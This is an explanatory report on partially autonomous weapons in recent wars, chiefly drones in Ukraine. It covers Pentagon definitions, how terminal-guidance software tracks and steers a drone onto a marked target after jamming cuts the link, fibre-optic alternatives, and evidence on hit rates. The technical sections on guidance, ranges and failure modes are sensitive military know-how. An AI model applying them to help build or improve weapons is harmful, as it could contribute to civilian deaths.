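# Partially autonomous weapons in recent wars and the disputes between governments and AI developers over military use

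## What is a partially autonomous weapon?

A partially autonomous weapon is one in which a machine performs some steps of an attack and a person performs the others. Typically, the pilot of a small drone picks out a vehicle through the camera, and software then steers the drone into it. Older weapons that predate the current interest in artificial intelligence also fit the description, such as a missile that homes in on an aircraft chosen by the crew that fires it.

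Three recent wars have drawn public attention to these weapons and to military AI more widely. Russia's war in Ukraine began with tanks and artillery and became a drone war. Drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. In the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023, the Israeli military used software to propose targets. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, AI automated or advised on some steps of an attack before and after a weapon is fired, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

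Governments also buy frontier models for military work. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini. Some developers want their contracts to forbid certain uses. In early 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, rejected contract changes that the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, had requested. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the changes would have removed safeguards against using Anthropic's models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Understanding what the weapons safeguard covers requires looking at an attack step by step.

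### The steps of an attack

Soldiers and analysts call the sequence that leads from spotting a target to striking it the kill chain. Authors divide it in different ways, but six steps are enough to describe the systems in these wars:

1. Find: a person or a sensor detects something that might be a target.
2. Identify: a person or a program works out what it is, for instance a tank or a tractor.
3. Select: a person or a program picks this object as the one to attack.
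4. Approve: a person with the authority to do so permits the attack.
5. Steer: the weapon travels to the target, and a pilot or a program corrects its course.
6. Assess: someone examines the result and decides whether to strike again.

A machine can take over any one of these steps and leave the others unchanged. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts three to six people behind a single strike: a pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides on the attack. Software can make such a drone partially autonomous in different ways, and the resulting drones fail differently. If the software takes over the flight for the last few hundred metres, the machine steers, but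 the commander still decides on the attack. If the software instead labels vehicles on the pilot's screen, the machine helps to identify targets, and a wrong label on a tractor can mislead the pilot even though the pilot flies the drone all the way to impact.

Real attacks mix these arrangements. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone also carried software that could adjust its path after it lost the radio signal, identify and rank targets in the camera picture, and detonate on impact. The US government similarly argued in a 2018 white paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ "even across different functions in a weapon system".

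### The Pentagon's definitions

States have not agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon defines them for its own forces in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive replaced a 2012 version, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it again.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. The category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets by themselves but let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

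Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can acquire, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot. It can also provide terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the weapon to its target during the last part of the flight. The only decision the operator has to keep is what to attack. A drone whose pilot chooses a vehicle and whose software flies the final dive is therefore semi-autonomous under the American definition.

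The classification depends heavily on how broadly the operator may describe the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a description that covers every tank of a certain model is too broad. Just Security gives a hypothetical example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the target the operator selected or have begun selecting targets themselves.

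A Russian strike on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed three civilians on 6 July 2026, raises a similar difficulty. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and its software then selected a specific object, probably the propane tanks. If the target was the station, a human selected it and the software only chose the point of impact, but if the target was the tanks, the drone selected it, as an autonomous weapon does.

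How an army uses a weapon can also change its category. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has identified a possible target, an operator must decide whether to attack. Just Security concludes that users reportedly operate this potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. On this reading, a person who accepts a machine's proposed target counts as having selected it. The definition doesn't set a minimum for how long or how carefully the person must consider the target.

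The directive requires that all these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people must be involved more broadly in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they need not control it by hand. US policy does not ban autonomous weapon systems, contrary to some news reports, although certain kinds need approval from senior officials.

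### Human in the loop and human on the loop

Public debate often uses different terms, which describe a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. A human is in the loop if the weapon attacks only after a person chooses or approves a target. A human is on the loop if the weapon attacks unless a person stops it, and out of the loop if nobody needs to act after activation and nobody supervises. The Congressional Research Service matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to supervised ones, and "out of the loop" to what it also calls full autonomy.

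The Pentagon classes a supervised weapon as an autonomous weapon system, but someone who objects to "fully autonomous weapons", the phrase that companies often use, may mean only weapons that run without supervision. Remote supervision also needs a working radio link. Jamming, which is radio interference that cuts a drone's control, video or satellite-navigation signal, can leave the supervisor unable to monitor the drone or intervene. Phrases such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India points out. Saying that a human is in the loop therefore means little without specifying which step that person performs and what information they have at the time.

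### Drone software, targeting systems and frontier models

News coverage of "military AI" can refer to three kinds of software that do quite different work.

A drone's vision software recognises objects in the camera picture, follows one as it moves, and can steer the drone towards it. Because the software runs on a computer on board, it can keep working when the radio link fails. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American weapon, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. Just Security notes, however, that operators flew them most of the way and gave up control only at the final dive.

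A targeting system at a headquarters combines intelligence data, such as drone video and satellite pictures, and proposes, ranks or matches targets for people to approve. A separate crew with a separate weapon carries out the attack. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is one example. CSIS describes it as software for intelligence and targeting that gives its users a common intelligence picture, and considers it less suited to planning missions or directing thousands of drones in real time.

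A frontier model handles general requests, so an analyst can ask it to summarise a stack of intelligence reports or answer a question about them. It is not connected to a weapon unless somebody builds that connection. When it assists an analyst, its mistakes affect an attack only if a person relies on its answer.

| Kind of software | Example | Steps the software performs or assists | What people do |
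|---|---|---|---|
| Vision software on a drone | Switchblade 600 (earlier versions) | Performs the last part of "steer" | Find, identify, select, approve, fly most of the way, assess |
| Targeting system | Maven Smart System | Assists "find" and "identify"; proposes targets for "select" | Select, approve, and strike with separate weapons |
| Frontier model | Claude, as an analyst's assistant | Assists "find", "identify" and "assess" with summaries and answers | Perform all six steps, with the model's help in some |

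A developer can also combine these kinds of software, for example by putting a frontier model inside a targeting system so that analysts can ask questions about the data in ordinary language.

The Switchblade is the only weapon in this table, and the directive applies only to weapon systems. CSIS considers this a serious gap because, in its view, the decision about whom to strike is moving from the munition to the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is inside a munition or commands one. The directive would then cover any military software agent whose actions can lead to a death. A targeting system that waits for human approval would still not count as autonomous under this definition, but it would come under the Pentagon's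 rules for testing and oversight.

An advantage of the proposal is that it covers the decision wherever it is made. But it is hard to say which systems it should exclude, because software that sorts video or drafts summaries also contributes indirectly to strikes. AI agents make that line even harder to draw. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and execute actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. Just Security finds no clear place for these systems in the Pentagon's categories.

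### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever mix of people and machines carries it out. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarizes three of its rules that come up throughout the debate on autonomy.

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim attacks only at military targets. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting.
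- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker expects is excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precautions in attack: attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

These duties fall on the people who use a weapon. The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that commanders remain accountable for every weapon they use, including one that operates without supervision. The duties also apply at different steps of an attack. Distinction matters most when someone identifies and selects a target, and proportionality when someone approves the strike. The duty to call off an attack lasts into the final seconds of flight, when a drone may already have lost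 contact with its pilot.

### Loitering munitions and the Kargu-2 report

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area, waits for a target and then dives onto it. Israel's Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone from the Turkish company STM, caused more alarm because its designers meant it for use against people. It can use machine learning to recognise objects, and an operator can also fly it manually.

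The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (March 2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo on the country, described the government's 2020 offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" used in the campaign. The panel wrote that their users had programmed them to attack without a data link to the operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (May 2021) reported the panel's account but cautioned that nobody knew whether the attack had killed any soldiers.

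The UN Panel of Experts on Libya established less than that title suggests. It listed the Kargu-2 among Turkish arms transfers that broke the embargo and described what the weapon could do. It wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops, which leaves open which of them made any given attack. It identified no strike that a Kargu-2 made without an operator, and no death from one. The "significant casualties" mentioned a few lines later refer to Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacked autonomously and said that an operator had to press a button. The Turkish official Ismail Demir also rejected the account in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, and said that Turkey's armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both men had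 reason to protect a Turkish product, but the panel published nothing that refutes them. The report is fair evidence that a weapon with this capability reached a battlefield, but it offers little support for the claim that a machine chose and killed a person there.

Accounts of newer weapons conflict partly because they use different standards for autonomy. Just Security cites reports that Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator, which would meet the Pentagon's definition. CSIS calls the same drone fully autonomous but says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", which would require a drone to receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it.

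## How does a drone complete an attack after losing its operator's signal?

An FPV drone often loses its pilot's signal shortly before it reaches the target. With terminal guidance, it can still finish the attack if the pilot marked the target before the video link failed.

C. J. Chivers of The New York Times described one such attack in a December 2025 account reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Ukrainian crews had tried to hit a building in Borysivka, but Russian jammers cut the link and the drones crashed. For the third attempt, a pilot with the call sign Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. He pointed one of its cameras at the eastern side of the building. His colleague Bober checked the picture against a digital map and agreed they had found the target. Lipa said "Locked in" and flipped a switch, and the drone dived without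 further commands. It lost its connection on the way down, kept correcting its course, and exploded against an outside wall. It was unclear whether the blast hurt any soldiers. The software only steered the drone to a target that the two men had identified, selected and approved.

### Why the signal fails near the target

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. A pilot who loses either link can hardly steer.

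The March 2025 CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers disrupt signals within about 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, so they cut a drone's signal during its final approach. Larger installations jam much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of the country's Unmanned Systems Forces.

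Even without jamming, a drone can lose its operator's signal as it descends toward a target, because hills or buildings can come between it and the pilot and block the radio link. Drones that use Starlink can also lose their connection, because a steep dive or sharp turn can point the antenna away from the satellites, as Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, explains in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

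CSIS reports that even a working link can delay signals between drone and pilot by two to three seconds, which can be enough to miss a fast vehicle.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a guidance module called TFL-1, a camera and small computer that fit on common FPV drones. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the controls. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a flight test outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and a red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock. He let go of the control stick, and the unarmed drone flew itself to the car.

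The company chose the conditions for both demonstrations. A video feed that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone is better evidence that the method works in combat. According to Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the drone locked onto its target and continued after losing its signal.

After the pilot locks onto a target, the software has to find it again in every new frame of video until impact. The simplest programs search each frame for the patch of pixels that most resembles the one the pilot marked. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking in ordinary digital cameras. The Fourth Law's module uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to handle the flight, and a neural network, a program that has learned from example pictures, to keep redrawing the target's outline as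 the drone gets closer.

The software steers the drone by the target's position in the camera image. If the target drifts towards the left edge of the frame, the drone turns left, and if it drifts downwards, the drone descends. The software repeats these corrections until impact. It doesn't need the coordinates of the drone or the target, so the final approach can continue without satellite navigation. The aim is fairly coarse, though. Operators told CSIS that a drone will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

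Published figures for the distance at which the software can take over vary widely:

- NPR gives 500 metres for The Fourth Law's drone. Інше ТВ's *Українські FPV-дрони отримали ШІ-наведення* (2025), relaying a report in Le Monde, gives 400 to 500 metres and quotes a soldier whose unit saw the module follow a moving target from 400 metres.
- Shumlianskyi (2026), in *American Hornet*, gives 300 to 500 metres for the Hornet, a longer-range American drone. His article relies on Russian examinations of wreckage and on media reports.
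- CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat for software that recognises targets, and up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions. The manufacturer ZIR System also claims 1 kilometre for its module.
- A Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

The best-supported range for cheap drones is 300 to 500 metres, since a user's test and reports on two different products gave roughly this figure. The range depends heavily on the camera and the size of the target. A Ukrainian engineer quoted by Інше ТВ said his unit would need better cameras to recognise people reliably.

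The modules are cheap, judging by one company's product. CSIS puts the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, and Kyiv Independent puts it at roughly $70. Інше ТВ reports that it costs no more than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone.

### Tracking an object and recognising a class of objects

A program that only tracks doesn't need to identify what it is following. The pilot can mark a bunker, a soldier or a missile launcher, and the program looks for the same thing in the next frame.

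An algorithm must be trained to recognise a class of objects, such as trucks. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL in June 2026 that developers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled images. It learns which colours, patterns and textures go with each label, and can then find a truck that nobody has marked.

Many newer systems both follow a target the pilot has marked and recognise types of object. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder of Reuters in November 2025 that his system had a "memory bank" trained on cars, motorcycles and other objects. If he sets his mark while a car is still 2 to 3 kilometres away, he said, the system adjusts to the car. According to the manufacturer's account in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence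 module*, the AURA AI module also draws rectangles around possible targets, including ones the pilot might have missed, and the drone attacks after the operator confirms.

| What the person does | What the software does | Who selects the object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks an object | Follows it | The person | A basic target lock |
| Marks an object roughly | Adjusts the mark to a vehicle it recognises, then follows it | The person, with a correction by the software | Mex's system |
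| Confirms an object the software has outlined | Finds and labels candidates, then follows the chosen one | The person, from the software's suggestions | Kolibri drone with AURA AI |
| Sends the drone to an area | Finds an object and attacks it | The software | The Zaporizhzhia strike, if the propane tanks were the target |

When a person specifies only a place or a type of target, the software picks the individual object. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where the drone then searches by itself. He warns that an error on the way could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a claim by the Ukrainian developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that drones in a Ukrainian test selected and attacked targets without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Brave1, a Ukrainian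 government programme for defence technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes.

The choice of target could also pass from the pilot to the drone by accident. Suppose a pilot marks the second truck in a column, the link fails, and the truck disappears behind some trees. A program that only compares pixels may lose the target. A program that recognises trucks can look for a truck again, but it may find the third one. The drone would then attack a vehicle that no person had selected, even though the pilot had approved the attack.

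### Finding the way without satellite navigation

Terminal guidance works only once the target is in view. Reaching the target area without GPS is a separate problem, and it matters most for drones that fly tens or hundreds of kilometres.

One solution is terrain matching, which American industry pioneered decades ago. As the journalist David Axe describes it, a downward-looking camera films the ground, and a computer compares the pictures with stored images to work out the drone's position. Another method, visual odometry, uses the shift in the scene between frames to estimate how far the drone has moved. Both methods need visible features on the ground. The American company Skydio told CSIS that its visual navigation at first worked only below 30 metres because the cameras picked up too little detail from higher up. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres.

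A drone can have autonomous navigation without autonomous guidance for the final approach, or the other way around. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi, which has struck Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route autonomously, but according to CSIS its operators mainly steer the final approach by hand. On a cheap FPV drone with a guidance module, the operator flies the route and the module steers the final approach.

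### How the guidance fails

The lock may break when a vehicle drives through shadow or under trees, because the vehicle can look so different from one frame to the next that simple pixel tracking loses it. The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that his software recognises the target through such changes. The manufacturer that Stepanenko cites was less confident, calling the technology "raw" and saying that drones had trouble homing in on moving targets.

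The drone may also hit the wrong thing. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then veer away at the last moment and strike a pile of debris. The video doesn't show whether the software confused the two objects or the steering failed. Shumlianskyi reports that Hornets have missed because the automatic dive did not account for small obstacles. Some also switched from vehicles to infantry, which he takes as a sign that soldiers may be on the list of priority targets. An operator could also have redirected the drones, so these cases are weak evidence of a software error.

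Camouflage affects recognition more than tracking. In 2026 Russian forces painted trucks with zebra stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures in the training data, although a person can easily see through the disguise. The Ukrainian commander Mykola Kolesnyk says in United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* that his units will hit the striped trucks anyway. Both can be right if the pilot marks the truck and the software only has to follow it. But if the pilot mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one and marks it, good tracking software will steer the drone into the decoy.

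Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the picture that all of these functions rely on, and smoke can hide the target. In a test described by the Kyiv Independent, a drone used onboard software and pictures from a reconnaissance aircraft to find a parked car. Light rain blurred its camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered, time that a drone already diving at a target would not have.

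The most serious failure for civilians is a drone completing its attack after circumstances at the target have changed since the pilot marked it. Soldiers may surrender, or civilians may walk up to the vehicle. Tracking software follows an object's appearance and doesn't assess whether it is still lawful to attack. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told the Kyiv Independent that software could tell a tank from a human, but that nobody had found a way to tell a soldier from a civilian. If the link is down, the pilot can't call off the attack. The drone may fly normally throughout, and the video may look like a successful hit.

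This danger lasts longer the further the drone is from its target when it locks on. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. Locking on from further away helps the drone get through jamming but also gives the situation on the ground more time to change.

### Fibre-optic cable as an alternative

A fibre-optic drone unspools a cable thinner than fishing line, which carries commands and video between drone and pilot. Jammers have no radio link to disrupt, so the pilot can steer the drone or turn it away until impact.

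Russia first used fiber-optic drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian forces in its Kursk region, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. Stepanenko found that both armies turned to these drones while struggling to make machine vision work at the front. The cable also works where terrain would block a radio signal. Hindustan Times' *How Old-School Tech Is Rewiring Drone Warfare in Ukraine* describes a pilot who flew one under a bridge and found a Russian soldier asleep inside a concrete support.

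The length of the cable limits the drone's range. Hindustan Times gave a usual maximum of 20 kilometres in July 2025. By February 2026 the Atlantic Council reported strikes at over 30 kilometres and a Ukrainian model that reached about 40. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger massive fiber optic cable shortage* gives a maximum of 100 kilometres (62 miles) in November 2026. The drone has to lift the entire spool at take-off, so a longer cable leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. A guidance module adds little more than a small computer and perhaps a better camera.

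Cable has also become expensive. UNN's *Russia is actively purchasing Chinese fiber-optic cable amid a shortage of material*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the price rose from about $4 per kilometre in the spring of 2026 to nearly $30 for high-quality fibre. Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the drone manufacturer TAF Industries, said the cable for a 30-kilometre flight could cost nearly $1,000, at least ten times the price of The Fourth Law's module. The increase may have started earlier. Soha's *Starlink rẻ hơn cáp quang điều khiển máy bay không người lái* reports that in March 2026 Oleksiy Babenko, who runs another Ukrainian drone company, was already basing his calculations on $20 per kilometre, or $700 for 35 kilometres.

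Babenko said a Starlink terminal, at about $414, was now the cheaper choice, and UNN reports that some manufacturers are considering the switch. A drone that uses Starlink can lose its connection in a steep dive, so manufacturers that switch will have more reason to add terminal guidance.

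## How widely do Ukraine and Russia use autonomous functions, and how well do they work?

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones that CSIS says it built that year. Onboard guidance has spread since, but neither government appears to have published how many of its drones have it. Estimates are based on production claims, a few official tests and wreckage from crashed drones.

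### How many drones each side has

Officials often quote drone numbers without making clear whether they mean what factories could make, what the state has ordered, what soldiers received or what crews flew. The most recent figures count different things:

- Capacity: more than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones and could together produce over 8 million a year, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, cited in Digi24's *15.000 de drone pe zi*. Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, says in Kommersant's *Мантуров* that Russian factories can supply more than 15,000 a day, or roughly 5.5 million a year.
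- Plans and orders: Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says in Novyny.LIVE's *Сирський*, citing military intelligence. Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*, reports a Russian order for more than 100,000 drones this year, which Ukrainian intelligence calls a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences.
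- Output: Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimates in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* that Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026. Syrskyi said in January that Russia was making over 400 long-range drones a day, according to UNN's *Russia overfulfilled state order for long-range drones, producing over 400 UAVs daily*.
- Deliveries: Russian troops received more than 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024, and about 4,000 FPV drones a day went to the front, President Vladimir Putin said in remarks that Kommersant quotes.
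- Combat use: Ukraine's drone units flew almost 357,000 missions in April 2026 and hit more than 160,700 confirmed targets, by Syrskyi's count. Ukraine also sends more than 300 long-range drones a day at targets inside Russia, and President Volodymyr Zelensky wants to reach 1,000, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

Firsov's estimate looks high because it would require Ukraine's FPV factories to run at full capacity. LB.ua's *Drone Deal між Україною та США* (2026) reports that the arms industry as a whole runs at 30 to 40% of capacity because the government cannot pay for more. FPV makers may be busier than average, but at the average rate they would make about 2.4 to 3.2 million drones a year.

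Russia's plan for 7.3 million also calls for caution. It exceeds the capacity that Manturov claims, and he has good reason to make Russian industry sound strong, so Russia may well miss the target.

Drones now do most of the fighting. Former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September that they account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

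### What share has an autonomous function

How widely Ukraine and Russia use autonomous functions depends heavily on what counts as one. If following a stored route without a pilot is enough, long-range drones generally qualify. CSIS calls autonomous navigation indispensable for Ukraine's long-range strike drones, which must cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their routes usually contain more than 1,000 waypoints that take them around air defences.

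FPV drones with terminal guidance are a newer and much smaller category. By June 2024, Ukraine was using some drones that could attack a preselected target. Oleksandr Bornyakov, a deputy minister of digital transformation, told Janes that month that operators typically chose the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away.

More recent official statements describe fast growth but give no total. In September 2026, the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reported that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It also said that Ukrainian units used more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. Without a starting number, the tenfold rise doesn't show how common AI-guided strikes have become. An increase from 500 hits a month to 5,000 would bring AI guidance to about 3%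 of the hits that Syrskyi counted in April, while an increase from 5,000 to 50,000 would bring it to almost a third.

Fibre-optic cable reduces the number of drones that need autonomous guidance, because pilots keep control through the cable until impact and have little reason to pay for a guidance module. Cable-controlled drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Other parts of Ukraine's forces may have chosen differently.

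The clearest figure for Russia covers a single model, the V2U. Serhii Beskrestnov, a drone expert who works closely with the Ukrainian military and has inspected recovered V2Us, said in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025). That is about 1% of the daily FPV drone deliveries Putin reported for 2024. The total share of Russian drones with autonomous functions is higher, since the Lancet and other models also carry recognition software.

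### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most often quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 paper for CSIS, which relied on interviews with Ukrainian units and drone companies. War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, gave similar numbers without describing any measurement. The September 2026 test by Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, had fixed rules.

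| Source | Without guidance | With guidance | Targets and conditions | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | About 10–20% | About 70–80% | Combat, mixed targets | Soldiers and companies, in interviews |
| CSIS | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Not given | Combat, small FPV drones | Frontline operators, in interviews |
| War Room | 30–50% | About 80% | Not specified | A commentator |
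| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine | Not tested | At least 2 hits in 3 attempts for six of seven companies | A moving, lightly armoured vehicle on a test course | The buyer |

CSIS's main figures are estimates by people who fly or sell these drones. Bondar writes that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on them, but she presents no test results or mission records. Companies benefit from high figures, and soldiers may remember successful attacks better than failed ones.

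The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. According to the paper's summary, guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. A success rate of 70 to 80% would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times that of a skilled pilot who already hits 30 to 50% of the time, but seven to eight times that of a beginner who hits once in ten attempts. Guidance therefore helps most when an army is short of experienced pilots.

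Two other claims add little independent support. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) highlighted Bondar's finding that crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but that reduction follows from the success rates. At 12%, a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. War Room's "before" figure matches the range CSIS gives for skilled pilots, so it may come from the same interviews.

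The ministry's test is better evidence because the ministry, as the buyer, set the same task for every company. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto the moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. In May 2025, a manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at that distance. Sixteen months later, six companies completed the task, though with fairly large drones that could carry at least 2 kilograms.

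Each company had only three attempts, so a drone that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing. If all seven drones had been that unreliable, there would have been only about a 6% chance of six or more passing, so most of these systems probably hit such a vehicle more often than they miss. The ministry does not mention jamming, camouflage or bad weather, and the drones did not have to choose between a real target and a decoy. A hit rate of around 70% is therefore believable under good conditions, but CSIS's figures for combat remain unverified.

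Syrskyi's totals for April are also inconclusive. Dividing confirmed hits by missions gives 45%, but some missions may have been reconnaissance flights, and several drones may have attacked the same target.

Product descriptions mostly cover the kinds of target a drone can hit. According to a CSIS paper, the widely used VGI-9 module can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour, while ZIR System's module has a limit of 64 kilometres per hour and an accuracy of about 90 centimetres. The Russian manufacturer ZALA Aero has reported that its Lancet drones struck fast-moving Ukrainian boats. None of these claims includes the number of misses.

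### The June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases

Operation Spiderweb is the best-known Ukrainian attack using drones with autonomous software. Trucks carried small drones close to airfields deep inside Russia, where the drones attacked parked bombers. People selected the final targets, according to Just Security, and the software was a backup that could finish an attack if the radio signal failed.

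Parked bombers are unusually easy targets for machine vision because they are large and out in the open, and attackers can collect pictures of each model in advance. A program that recognises a bomber on a runway could still fail to find a camouflaged truck in a forest. It is also unclear how many drones lost their signal and had to rely on the software, so the raid's success can't be credited to autonomy.

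### Russia's V2U

The V2U is the strongest candidate for an autonomous weapon system in this war. It is a propeller-driven loitering munition that a crew launches from a catapult. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* lists a wingspan of about 1.2 metres, a speed of 60 kilometres per hour and a flight time of up to an hour. Its 2.9-kilogram warhead can wreck a vehicle.

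Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but not the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. Observers at the front reported that V2Us selected targets independently and flew in groups, using visual markings to coordinate. Bondar says Russia has continued to develop the drone despite civilian casualties.

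A year earlier, she had said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. The V2U had only just begun to appear at the front then, so new evidence could explain why her view changed.

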